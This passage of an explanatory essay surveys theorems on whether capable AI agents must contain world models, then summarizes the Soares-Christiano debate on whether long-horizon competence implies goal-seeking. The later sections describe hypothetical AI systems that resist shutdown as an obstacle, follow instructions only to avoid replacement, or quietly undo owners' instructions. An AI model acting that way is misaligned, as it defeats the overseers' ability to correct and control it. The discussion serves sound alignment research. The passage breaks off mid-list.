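- It stores as little as it can while remaining optimal.
- For any two different sets of probabilities, at least one of the possible later tasks has a different best response.

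The note can be in any code, but it must contain those probabilities and nothing else. Such a note is a model in a much stronger sense than the constant function in the cellar.

The conditions about optimal decisions and minimal storage are hard to meet. Training doesn't produce perfect policies, and a robot with plenty of memory could keep its whole video of the tour and wait until evening to work out what it needed. Real networks meet the four conditions only roughly, if at all, so Wentworth's post doesn't establish what one reader took it to show, that neural networks trained on very complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments, though this may be true. The more useful lesson is that a model becomes necessary because the regulator may face many different tasks, while perfect success at a single task may not require one.

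### Changing the environment or changing the goal

Later theorems allow for imperfect policies with unlimited memory. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved one about agents that have to cope with changes in their environment. An agent's regret is how much worse it does than the best possible policy on the same task. If an agent keeps its regret low under a large enough set of changes, it must have learned an approximate causal model, which can be used to predict what would happen if someone intervened to change part of the environment.

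Suppose that whenever the robot mops, there is a 90% chance that the floor gets wet and a warning light comes on at the same moment, and a 10% chance that neither happens. These numbers fit a house in which wet floors switch on the light. They also fit a strange house in which the mop switches on the light and the light sets off a sprinkler. If someone removes the bulb, mopping will still wet the floor in the first house but not in the second. A robot that keeps doing well after changes like this must have information about what causes what.

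In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent whose environment stays the same while its goals vary. They conclude that coping with new goals takes strictly less knowledge than coping with new environments. For example, as long as nobody touches the bulb, the robot can use the 90% figure alone to plan for any goal that involves the floor and the light, without knowing which causes which. Richens and colleagues still prove that an agent which copes with enough new goals must have a predictive model of its environment, and their proof includes a procedure for extracting that model from the agent's choices.

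They present the theorem as an answer to an old dispute in robotics. In 1991 Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations, because the world is its own best model. Model-free training seemed to support him, since it has produced agents that handle a wide range of tasks. The theorem implies that if such an agent is good enough at enough tasks, it has learned a world model anyway.

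### What the 2025 theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, which doesn't change over time or depend on what happened earlier. The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other, so the environment can't include irreversible changes, such as breaking a vase that nobody can mend.

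The theorem is stated in terms of goals that an agent is given and either achieves or fails to achieve, so it needs no reward function. The simplest goals are to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are built by putting these in sequence or joining sequences with "or". For example, a robot might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger, or clean the living room, then the kitchen, and then return. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, which is three here.

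The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, meaning that it receives a goal as an input, along with the history so far, and returns an action. (The theorem therefore has nothing to say about where goals come from.) The policy is deterministic, so it always gives the same action for the same goal and history. Finally, it has to be fairly competent. For every goal of depth $n$ or less,

$$P(\text{success}\mid \pi)\ \geq\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\text{success}\mid\pi').$$

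Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\delta$ is its failure rate compared with the best possible policy. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

These assumptions don't concern the agent's training or design, and they don't require its preferences to obey any axioms. An agent with preferential gaps could meet them, so the argument about completeness doesn't affect this theorem. People can also measure competence.

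Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates of the probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, each accurate to within some error. With accurate estimates for every state and action, we could simulate the environment under any policy.

### Reading a probability from a choice

Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to either fix a machine or find an engineer. If the repair usually fails and engineers are easy to find, a competent robot will find one. Its choice is therefore evidence about which plan is more likely to work. The proof uses pairs of plans for which this comparison reveals a single probability.

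Suppose the kitchen door sticks. When the cleaning robot pushes it, it gets through with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays where it is. We don't know this probability, but we can find it by giving the robot goals.

1. We choose a number of tries, such as 50, and a threshold $k$, starting at 0.
2. We tell the robot to push the door 50 times, going back to it after each success, and offer it two ways to win. If its very first action is to beep, it wins by getting through at most $k$ times. If its first action is to flash its lights, it wins by getting through more than $k$ times.
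3. We see whether it beeps or flashes.
4. We raise $k$ by one and repeat until the robot switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$".
5. We divide the value of $k$ at the switch by 50.

After its first action the robot can do nothing to improve its chances, apart from carrying out the tries. It has to push the door every time, it can always get back, and the probability never changes. The number of successes therefore behaves like the number of heads in 50 tosses of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time:

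$$P(r\text{ successes})=\binom{50}{r}\,0.3^{\,r}\,0.7^{\,50-r}$$

Adding up these probabilities gives the robot's chance of winning on each side.

| $k$ | At most $k$ successes | More than $k$ successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.22 | 0.78 | more than 12 |
| 13 | 0.33 | 0.67 | more than 13 |
| 14 | 0.45 | 0.55 | more than 14 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.43 | at most 15 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.32 | at most 16 |

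A perfect robot switches at 15, and 15 divided by 50 is 0.3.

An imperfect robot doesn't have much more freedom. If its failure rate is 0.1, it may choose the worse side only if that side's chance is at least 90% of the better side's, which means at least 47%. "At most 14" has a 45% chance and "more than 15" has a 43% chance, so the robot still has to switch at exactly 15. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 14, 15 or 16, giving an estimate between 0.28 and 0.32. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, it would have to switch between 11 and 19, giving an estimate between 0.22 and 0.38.

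Repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state gives us a complete model of the environment. We need to observe the robot's choices and know its goal at each point, but we don't need to look inside it. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a model and a policy, and this procedure infers the model from a goal and a policy.

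For each probability, the proof uses only one goal for each value of $k$, so the robot doesn't have to be good at every possible goal of a given depth either. Those goals are simple to describe in ordinary language, but in the theorem's formal language, "get through at most 15 times in 50 tries" is a list of every acceptable order of successes and failures, with more than three trillion entries.

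### How accurate the model has to be

The general result comes from the spread of the binomial distribution. In $m$ tries with success probability $p$, the average number of successes is $mp$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{mp(1-p)}$. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality limits how much probability can lie far from the average. A competent robot can't bet on a side that has too little probability, so its switch can't be far from the average either. It has to lie within

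$$\sqrt{\frac{mp(1-p)}{1-\delta}}$$

of $mp$. Dividing by $m$ gives the error of the estimate. A goal with $m$ tries has depth $n=2m+1$, with one sub-goal for the first action and two for each try. The final bound is therefore

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\ \leq\ \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $p$ is short for the true probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ and $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ is the estimate.

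For the sticking door with 50 tries, $n$ is 101. With a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is the square root of 0.42 divided by 90, or about 0.07, so the estimate must lie between about 0.23 and 0.37. The table shows that the robot would do much better. The bound is loose because Chebyshev's inequality has to hold for distributions of any shape. Richens and colleagues show that when $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error shrinks as the sum of a term proportional to $\delta/\sqrt n$ and a term proportional to $1/n$.

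The bound can still be useful when the failure rate is high, provided the goals are long enough. Suppose a robot succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible policy on goals of depth 901. The denominator is again 90, so the bound guarantees the same accuracy in estimating the door's probability from the robot's choices as it would for a robot that succeeds nine-tenths as often as the best policy on goals of depth 101.

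The bound is much weaker for rare events. Suppose one push in a hundred sets off the burglar alarm. At depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. There is a 61% chance that 50 pushes won't set off the alarm, so a perfect robot bets on "at most 0" immediately. A robot with no idea that pushing could set off the alarm would do the same. Their choices would differ only from about 70 pushes. So a policy can be very good at fairly long tasks and still lack information about unlikely accidents.

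Unlike the beliefs that Savage's theorem assigns to an agent, these estimates have to be roughly true, because a robot that was badly wrong about the door would bet on the wrong side and lose too often. Richens and colleagues also offer a version for agents with false beliefs. It assumes that an agent has a model and does nearly as well as possible by that model's standards, in which case the same questions reveal what the agent believes. Because of that assumption, this version can't show that an agent needs a model.

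For policies that meet its conditions, the theorem rules out one reading of the optimistic inference, in which training leaves a policy with only a small set of responses that carry no information about the consequences of each action. Taken as a whole, a policy that meets the conditions contains enough information to simulate the environment approximately, although this doesn't show that the policy uses that information to plan. In principle, the same information would be enough to work out how to achieve goals that never came up in training.

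### Why immediate goals need no model

All the estimates so far came from goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also consider policies whose goals concern only the very next state, such as "be in the kitchen one step from now". They prove that even if such a policy performs perfectly on all these goals, we can't infer a limit on any of the probabilities from it.

Suppose the robot can either push the door or ram it, and both work equally often. If it wants to be in the kitchen at the next step, pushing every time is optimal whether both methods work 1% of the time or 99% of the time, so we can't infer from the robot's choices how often they work. The proof generalizes this example. Any policy for goals about the next step is optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects.

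If pushing and ramming do differ, the robot's choice shows only which method works at least as often as the other. The robot could manage with a list of the best action for each situation and target, without distinguishing a door that opens 30% of the time from one that opens 60% of the time. The goals with 50 tries are different because they test the door's probability of opening against a threshold that we can change.

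The optimistic inference treats a trained policy as something close to a list of the best action for each situation. That may be right for immediate goals, even if the policy is perfect. It is harder to defend for an agent that has to find a fault in a large program, repair it and get the program through its tests, because the agent has to choose between plans whose success depends on many uncertain steps. But the theorem requires competence at a range of goals that put different outcomes in competition, so completing one long task doesn't satisfy it.

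### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in each state. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random actions. The shortest records contain an average of about five tries of each action in each state, and the longest contain about 100. For each length, they trained 10 agents on different records and averaged the results.

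They used simpler questions than those in the proof, with a weaker guarantee of accuracy. The agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures, instead of betting on a number of successes. With the sticking door, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.028, compared with 0.09 for two successes in a row and 0.027 for three. A robot that prefers two successes to ten failures, but ten failures to three successes, must put the break-even point between two and three successes. Taking the midpoint and solving $p^{2.5}=(1-p)^{10}$ gives an estimate of 0.28 for $p$, the chance of success on each try.

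More experience led to more accurate models. With questions of depth 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.156 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.032 for those with 10,000. Longer questions also helped at first. For the most experienced agents, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200, then stayed there up to depth 600. The remaining error probably came from what the agents hadn't learned, which longer questions can't correct.

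Richens and colleagues also measured how long a goal each agent could handle, defined as the greatest depth at which its average failure rate was at most 0.04. The error in the recovered model fell roughly as one over the square root of this depth, which matches how the theorem's bound depends on $n$. An agent that could handle goals four times as long therefore yielded a model with about half the error.

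This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals. Such an agent has a worst-case failure rate of 1, which makes the bound divide by zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A low average failure rate was enough in this experiment. That is encouraging for applying the result to real policies, which usually can't do some tasks at all, but an environment with 20 states is a very small test.

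The agents in the experiment were also model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used those estimates to answer the questions. The extraction procedure used only the answers, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to exist. The experiment provides no separate evidence that model-free training produces such models. For now, that claim rests on the theorem and on what researchers have found inside trained networks.

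## How much of a model success requires

The robot that bet on a sticking door had to succeed at many goals before we could infer a probability from its choices. A robot with only one job may need to know far less about its house. How much less depends on how we define success, and several papers from 2026 calculate this for different definitions.

### One fixed reward

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an observer who knows only that an environment has $n$ states and $m$ actions, and who treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. The observer then learns which policy earns the most of a certain reward in that environment. Harwood and colleagues prove that this gives the observer exactly $n\log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment, where a bit is the information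 in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

The policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state, so there are $m^n$ of them. Swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments. Exact ties are so rare that they don't affect the calculation. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments to $1/m^n$ of the total. This fraction is the same for any reward that depends on the state and isn't constant, and for all the usual ways of adding up reward over time.

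Suppose the cleaning robot has two rooms, a hall and a kitchen, and two actions, driving fast and driving slowly. It earns reward for being in the kitchen. The best action in each room is the one more likely to put it in the kitchen at the next step. We learn two bits from its policy, one for the better speed in each room. But we can't tell whether the two speeds get it out of the hall 90% and 80% of the time or 9% and 8% of the time.

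With 20 states and 5 actions, as in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, an optimal policy carries at most about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 free parameters, because each of the 100 combinations of state and action has 19 probabilities that can vary independently. Storing one bit about each parameter would take 1,900 bits, which would require the optimal policies for at least 41 different rewards.

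A table that lists one of five actions for each of 20 states also takes 46 bits to write down. The theorem therefore shows that every entry in an optimal table reflects a fact about the environment, but not that the policy needs anything besides the table. Someone who accepts the optimistic inference can accept this result, because a table that fits its environment perfectly is still only a list of responses. The theorem also covers only perfect policies without memory, and a real network may contain much more information than its behaviour on one task requires.

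### Low regret on average

Competence at many goals requires more of a world model, but the 2025 theorem on goal-conditioned policies does not apply to a language model that samples its words at random, observes only part of the world and sometimes fails completely.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces them with a single weaker condition, that the policy has low regret on average over some family of bets. Suppose a policy has to choose between two bets that win with probabilities $u_L$ and $u_R$. If it picks the worse bet with probability $w$, its regret as a fraction of the best possible success rate is

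$$\delta = w\,\frac{|u_L-u_R|}{\max(u_L,u_R)}.$$

Say the robot bets on whether a push will open a door, and the right bet wins 80% of the time. The wrong bet then wins 20% of the time, so choosing it loses 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 of the best success rate. If the robot's regret is 3%, it can make the wrong bet only 4% of the time, because 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04. Its success rate is then 0.96 × 80% + 0.04 × 20% = 77.6%, which is 97% of 80%.

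The same regret allows many more mistakes when the two bets are nearly equal.

| How often the right bet wins | How often a policy with 3% regret can make the wrong bet |
|---|---|
| 51% | 76.5% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 99% | 3% |

Low regret therefore shows that a policy can tell which way the odds lean when they lean clearly, and almost nothing about close calls.

Nayebi applies this result to the bets that Richens and colleagues used, assuming the policy can fully observe its environment. If the policy's average regret over these bets is low, an observer can still recover the transition probabilities with low average error. The 2025 experiment had suggested this, but the 2025 theorem didn't cover it.

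Under the original conditions, the bound on a policy's error shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer. The weaker condition gives a weaker guarantee, because only one part of Nayebi's bound shrinks with the number of tries, while the other depends only on average regret. With an average regret of 3%, the bound never falls below an average error of about 0.03, however long the goals are. This is reasonable, because a policy can have an average regret of 3% by betting perfectly on 97% of the goals and always losing on the rest, which might all concern the same corner of the house.

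### What a policy has to remember

Most real systems can't see everything that matters, so they have to rely on what they saw earlier. Suppose the robot is in the hall in front of the kitchen door, which looks the same every day. A push will open the door only 20% of the time on days when the robot has heard the owner lock it, and 80% of the time on days when the robot has heard nothing.

If the robot's memory is in the same state after both histories, it has to bet on "open" with the same probability $q$ after each. Its regret is $0.75(1-q)$ when the door is unlocked and $0.75q$ when it is locked, so the average of the two is 0.375 whatever $q$ is. Nayebi turns this into a general theorem. If every pair of histories and every bet were like this one, a robot with an average regret of 0.03 could have the same memory state after both histories in at most 8% of the pairs, since 0.03 divided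 by 0.375 is 0.08.

The theorem doesn't require the robot to remember everything it heard. If no bet depends on the lock, the robot can merge the two histories without doing any worse. Nayebi also shows that if two policies both have vanishing regret on the same family of bets, and neither remembers more than it needs for the clear-cut bets, their memories must distinguish the same histories. Little pushes real networks to remember only that much, so this is weak evidence that two trained networks will have matching memories.

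*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for policies that pursue ordinary goals instead of placing bets. If two hidden versions of an environment require different actions in the same visible state, a policy that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories in each when it reaches that state. How close to optimal the policy must be depends on how reliably good policies reach the state and how much the wrong action lowers performance.

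They tested this in a small grid with a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent is given the goal of reaching the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In one version of the grid, the controls for up and down are swapped, and the agent can find this out only by trying them. Networks with memory reached the right end in 75% to 88% of trials, while a network without memory did so in 19%. A network that the researchers told about the controls succeeded every time. The 19% figure exaggerates the value of memory, because picking an arm and sticking to it would succeed half the time. The network without memory often wavered at the fork or went back down the corridor.

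Yamin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell from a network's internal activity at the fork whether the controls were swapped. When a network first arrived there, the classifier did no better than chance, since nothing in the corridor reveals the answer. After the network had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was right 97% to 100% of the time for the networks with memory, but still only 50% of the time for the network without memory.

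A network's memory can record that the controls are swapped without containing a full model of the grid. Yamin and colleagues prove that an observer can decode approximate transition probabilities from a policy's memory, but only under a further condition. The memory must contain enough information to estimate how well each action would serve an additional set of goals, which test what happens at the next step. In the experiment, they trained a decoder to predict the next position from a network's memory and its action. At the fork, the decoder was wrong 17% of the time for the best of the networks that had to infer the controls, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common result. So the memory contained useful information about what the controls did, but the decoder didn't recover all of it.

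### From the side of one half to the size of a probability

A simple bet on whether something will happen doesn't show how far its probability is from one half. Suppose the trash can is in the kitchen with probability 0.6 in one house and 0.9 in another. A perfect robot bets on the kitchen in both houses. Nayebi constructs a pair of environments like this in which the best bet is the same for every possible series of actions and every event that might follow. Even if we could ask a perfect policy every such question, we would learn only whether each probability is above or below one half.

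We get a better estimate if the robot chooses between a bet that the can is in the kitchen and a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning, rather than between betting for and against the kitchen. We offer it ten tickets, one at a time, with chances of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. A perfect robot prefers the bet to the six worst tickets if the can is in the kitchen with probability 0.6, and to the nine worst if the probability is 0.9. We estimate the probability as the share of tickets that the robot turns down.

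For a policy that isn't perfect, Nayebi proves that the average squared error is at most

$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2},$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average regret over these choices and $K$ is the number of tickets. With ten tickets and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. With a regret of 3%, the bound rises to 0.25, which is too loose to distinguish 0.6 from 0.8. To bring it down to 0.1 we would need a regret below 0.4%. The reason is that preferring a 65% ticket to a 60% chance, or the reverse, makes little difference to how often the robot wins. A policy can therefore do well with only a rough idea of most probabilities, as long as it knows which way the clear-cut choices go.

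### Goals that a policy can achieve without seeing them

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to random policies and hidden states. It keeps the theorem's limit on the failure rate for every goal, but the limit now has to be below one half. At one half, a robot could toss a coin for every bet on the door, and its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

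Cifuentes also avoids the enormous formal goals of the original proof. He needs only choices between a run of successes and a run of failures, much like the simpler questions in the 2025 experiment. For a deterministic policy with a failure rate below one half, the error also shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

His result about hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if the robot works in total darkness and can never tell where it is. The goals still concern the robot's actual location, and they have no deadline. If the robot wanders at random for long enough, it will reach the door and push it as often as the goal requires, and no cleverer way of moving would improve its chances. The only decision that matters is which bet it makes at the start, and it can win that bet without ever finding out.

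Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals concern only what the robot observes. If every room looks and feels the same, a policy can achieve all such goals perfectly without containing any information about the house. A penalty for taking too long might also break the result. Goals about hidden facts are plausible for trained systems, though. A coding agent can earn its reward by passing software tests it never sees, so training can favour policies that are right about those tests.

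### Three meanings of "contains a world model"

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that people use "world model" for learned simulators, video generators and many other things, and that even a policy can count as containing an implicit one. When discussing the theorems, it helps to separate three claims this phrase can express.

The weakest claim is that an observer can recover a model from the policy's behaviour. If we know which goals the robot received and how it bet, we can calculate that the door opens 30% of the time. But we could do the same with a robot that only follows a lookup table. Its table could have 51 entries, one for each value of $k$ from 0 to 50, that make it bet on "more than $k$" up to 14 and on "at most $k$" from 15 onwards. Anyone who reads the table can work out the door's probability, but the robot can't use the entries to choose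 between the door and a longer route through the pantry, because nothing connects them to that choice.

A stronger claim is that particular internal states encode the model. In the grid with the fork, a classifier could read the state of the controls from the networks' activity. The theorems about memory support this kind of claim, but only for facts that a policy has to learn while acting and use later. For example, the robot has to remember whether the owner locked the door today. But if the door has opened 30% of the time throughout training, training may have built that fact into the robot's responses, as in the table of bets, without creating a separate state for it.

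The strongest claim is that the policy uses the model to plan, choosing between actions by predicting what each would lead to. Neither of the weaker claims implies this. A classifier may find information in a network that has no effect on what the network does, so to check for planning, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the policy's choices change to match. They have found planning in some networks.

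Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model in the weakest sense, and they state that their theorem doesn't show how the policy uses it. An agent might also have an accurate model but plan badly with it. Its choices would then reveal little about the model, and examining its internal activity could reveal more.

The difference between these claims matters a lot for the optimistic inference. An observer can recover the same probability from the table of bets as from a policy that plans with its model, but only the planning policy can find a new route when the old one fails. So the recovery theorems don't rule out that a policy is just a very large collection of responses.

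### Do the goals in the proofs resemble real tasks?

The 2025 paper uses goals like pushing a door 50 times and beeping if the system expects to get through at most 15 times. Nobody trains a system to do this, and Harwood and colleagues call the paper's goals unnatural and give this as a reason for studying ordinary rewards instead. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of goals would also work. This is plausible, because the proof needs a set of goals to make success depend on how likely various results are.

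Ordinary work can also require an agent to estimate probabilities. Suppose a software test sometimes fails even when the code has no bug. After a failure, a coding agent can run the test again or start looking for a bug. The right choice depends on how likely the failure is to be a false alarm and how long a search would take. If searches are quick in some projects and slow in others, the break-even probability varies, as the chances on the lottery tickets did. An agent that chooses well in all the projects must have the probability roughly right. But if one choice is always clearly better in the tasks it trains on, the agent only needs to know which one.

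Regret is also difficult to measure on real tasks, because we usually don't know how well the best possible policy would do. An agent that completes 60% of its tasks might have a regret near zero if the rest are impossible, or 40% if all of them can be done. For software problems with known solutions, the failure rate is a reasonable substitute for regret.

A system's competence is also uneven. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no imperfect policy that is deterministic and memoryless can keep its failure rate below a fixed limit on goals of every length. Small shortfalls multiply, so a policy that does 99% as well as possible on one sub-goal may do only about 5% as well as possible on a sequence of 300. The result doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which considers goals up to a fixed length, but it makes uniform competence a poor description of any real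 agent.

Lu and colleagues therefore ask which parts of a model we can trust. If a policy does well at goals that depend on a single transition, such as passing through a particular door, then we can accurately infer the probability of that transition from its choices. Where it does badly, we can always invent a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An observer who looks only at the policy's choices can't tell the two cases apart, so their test checks each transition against an independent measurement of the environment.

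An experiment applied this to agents that planned routes through a maze of 625 cells using incomplete maps. The agents took nearly the best route when a key and a door were at places that had passed the test, but often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were at places that had failed it. These agents had explicit models from the start, so the experiment shows that the test can find the good parts of a model, but not that training produces a model.

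Real tasks often depend on a few critical steps. Lu and colleagues give the example of an online shopping agent that has to log in, select the right version of an item and submit the order form. It can be very successful with an accurate model of those steps and false beliefs about the rest of the website. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from more natural goals, such as the instruction "pick up the red block". A robot arm can carry this out whether it is building a tower or clearing a table, as long as nothing is on top of the block. They prove that an agent that reliably achieves such results must have a partial model, covering the actions that achieve them. In their experiments with a simulated robot, planning with a partial model earned more reward than planning with a full one, because it left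 fewer options to search through. Even a very capable system may therefore do better without a complete model.

Language models have another source of world knowledge. As Zhu describes, they learn to predict the next token of internet text before any reinforcement learning begins, and that text is full of actions and their consequences. This training is closer to the lottery tickets than the simple bets are, because the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. If a word comes next 90% of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 0.6 will have a higher average loss than one that gives it 0.9. But the model learns to predict what people wrote, which is not always what would happen if the model itself acted.

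Nayebi concludes that the structure a policy needs depends on the tasks it is tested on, and that no theorem can guarantee that a policy draws distinctions its goals never test. Suppose all of a coding agent's tasks end as soon as the tests pass. The agent may need a good model of how code affects test results, but its success doesn't imply that it models how its changes will affect users a month later. It may still have learned something about that from text.

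## Robust pursuit of an outcome and where a goal comes from

A robot with an accurate model of its house could use that model equally well to put the trash in the can or to scatter it over the kitchen floor. The theorems about world models don't establish which it will do, or whether it will keep at it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that we can already infer part of the answer from success at hard tasks.

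### Returning to the same target

Soares was replying to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything and asked when those who had predicted goal-seeking AI would change their minds. He thought the models' lack of wants was more or less the same fact as their weakness at long projects, such as large, novel engineering projects. His reasoning has three premises.

1. Long, hard tasks in the real world keep producing obstacles that nobody foresaw.
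2. To succeed, a system has to get past each obstacle and return to the same target. If every obstacle sends it off towards something new, it will rarely reach the target it started with.
3. A system that brings about the same outcome from many starting points, and despite many obstacles, "wants" that outcome in a behavioural sense.

So a system that is good at such tasks wants something, in this sense.

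A long task takes a lot of persistence. Suppose the cleaning robot's job involves 100 obstacles, and after each one there is a 5% chance that it drifts off to some other job. It will finish the original job about 0.6% of the time. To finish half the time, it needs about a 99.3% chance of returning to the job after each obstacle.

Soares explains what he means by wanting with an example from Yudkowsky. We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start talking about its goals, whatever mechanism produced this behaviour. Soares makes no claim about an AI's internal states or whether they resemble human feelings of desire. His conclusion is therefore about robust success, and it doesn't imply that the system contains anything like the planner's list of scores.

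Soares calls his point almost tautological, and the third premise is indeed a definition, one that makes wanting a matter of degree. A chess program that wins no matter what its opponent plays wants checkmate in this sense, and probably nothing else. An autopilot brings a plane back to its heading after every gust but does nothing to stop someone pulling out its fuse. So we need to know which obstacles a system can get past, as well as which outcome it wants.

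The first premise doesn't hold for every long task. Another of Soares's examples was a long book series with lots of foreshadowing. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered that this doesn't sound very hard, because a writer can decide what will happen, note it down and then add hints to the earlier chapters.

For tasks that do bring surprises, Soares has a good argument that a plan made in advance can't replace persistence. Twenty successive experiments, each with three possible results, can turn out in about 3.5 billion ways, and a complete plan would need instructions for all of them. A surprising result may also require the experimenter to rethink the problem. Something that thinks during the project has far less work to do, because it considers only the results that actually occur.

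A little evidence also supports the second premise. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) reports that AI agents' scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. This fits Soares's account, but more capable models tend to score higher on most tests, so the correlation may partly reflect general ability.

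### Goals that come from the prompt

In his main objection, Christiano accepts that something has to keep returning to the target. Suppose a language model is good at answering "Which action would get the most X?" A simple program repeats this question after every obstacle and carries out the answer, so the program and model together achieve X. If the user replaces X with Y, the same model works just as well. The model may not have either as a goal and may only be good at working out which actions lead to which results.

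Christiano thinks that arguments like Soares's are persuasive mostly because they switch between two meanings of "want". If any system that completes a long task counts as wanting to complete it, then people can change what the system wants by typing a different prompt. But the usual arguments about dangerous AI depend on a system having wants that people can't easily control or test, and completing a long task doesn't show that a system has such wants. He therefore rejects Soares's statement that success at long tasks without wants would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise".

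Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that a system that wants whatever its prompt specifies still wants something. Such a system might be very safe, but Soares hadn't said the wants would be hidden or uncontrollable. Christiano answered that it would then be better just to show people examples of language models achieving goals, and warn them that more competent agents would be scary if they wanted something that conflicted with what people want. Kokotajlo said this was almost exactly what he usually told people. By then they agreed that prompted agents can pursue outcomes, and the open question was whether future systems would also have aims that nobody had given them.

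In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt described how an AI might complete a long project without wanting the final result. Suppose the project lasts six months, and a reviewer scores each hour of the AI's work by how much it seems to help. Greenblatt thought this would more likely produce an AI that wants each hour's work to impress the reviewer. He compared this to a company, which can achieve long-term goals even if its employees don't share them. Someone objected that companies depend on employees who want to satisfy their bosses. Greenblatt agreed, but said these wants may not extend very far into the future, which matters a lot for how dangerous they are.

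Whether the AI in this example pursues the six-month result depends on what we count as part of the AI. A calculator doesn't pursue profit, although it may be part of an automated trading system that does. Likewise, a language model may have no persistent aim, while the model together with the program that keeps prompting it has one. People can read and change that aim because it is a line of text, but they may not be able to do either if the aim is in the model's weights.

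Greenblatt expected this reassurance to fail if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating people or following procedures that engineers had written. Companies have since used much more reinforcement learning to train agents, so it is less safe now than in 2023 to assume that an agent's aims are all in its prompt.

### What the theorems assume about goals

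The 2025 theorem about world models concerns systems of the kind Christiano described, since the policy takes its goal as an input. The robot that bet on the sticking door didn't need to want to reach the kitchen. An accurate world model is equally useful for every objective, so finding one in a policy is not evidence that the policy has any particular aim.

The theorem's conditions exclude even some systems that have a persistent goal of their own. If a robot always puts trash in the can and ignores its owner's instructions, its failure rate on the goal of putting trash on the shelf is 1. The robot can't meet the conditions if that goal is among those tested.

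The proofs show that a system can serve many goals, but a robot could meet the conditions and still have a goal of its own. That goal might never conflict with the ones it receives, or the robot might follow instructions to keep its owner from replacing it. The theorem doesn't cover what such a robot does when nobody has given it a goal.

We can find out where a robot's target comes from by changing only the instruction. If the robot starts putting trash on the shelf as soon as we ask, the instruction supplied the target. If it moves the trash back to the can when we leave, it has an aim we didn't give it.

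A robot that switches targets when told to might still have the aim of doing whatever its owner wants. We could test for this by leaving the instruction on a note in another room and telling the robot only that there is a note. If prompts just set its target, it may stay where it is, whereas a robot that aims to follow instructions would go and look for the note.

To work out exactly what a system is aiming for, we need to see how it behaves when its surroundings change. Richens and colleagues note that we can fully determine a policy's reward function only if we know its optimal behaviour in several environments. For example, a policy that collects coins and a policy that goes right look the same when the coin is always on the right, so we have to move the coin to distinguish them.

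### When persistent pursuit might be safe

Soares expects trouble from any system that is very good at getting past obstacles. He thinks it will treat people who try to shut it down as one more obstacle. In his review of Soares's essay, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, accepts the main point but disputes that the system will treat people this way.

Byrnes explains the main point as two reactions to one observation. Language models don't seem to try hard to achieve distant goals on their own. For people worried about AI, this is good news. For people who want an AI that can start and run a company, it is a defect, and they are trying to fix it. If they succeed, the good news disappears too. Byrnes thinks this is correct but obvious, and he faults Soares for not discussing any of the reasons for hope. He gives three:

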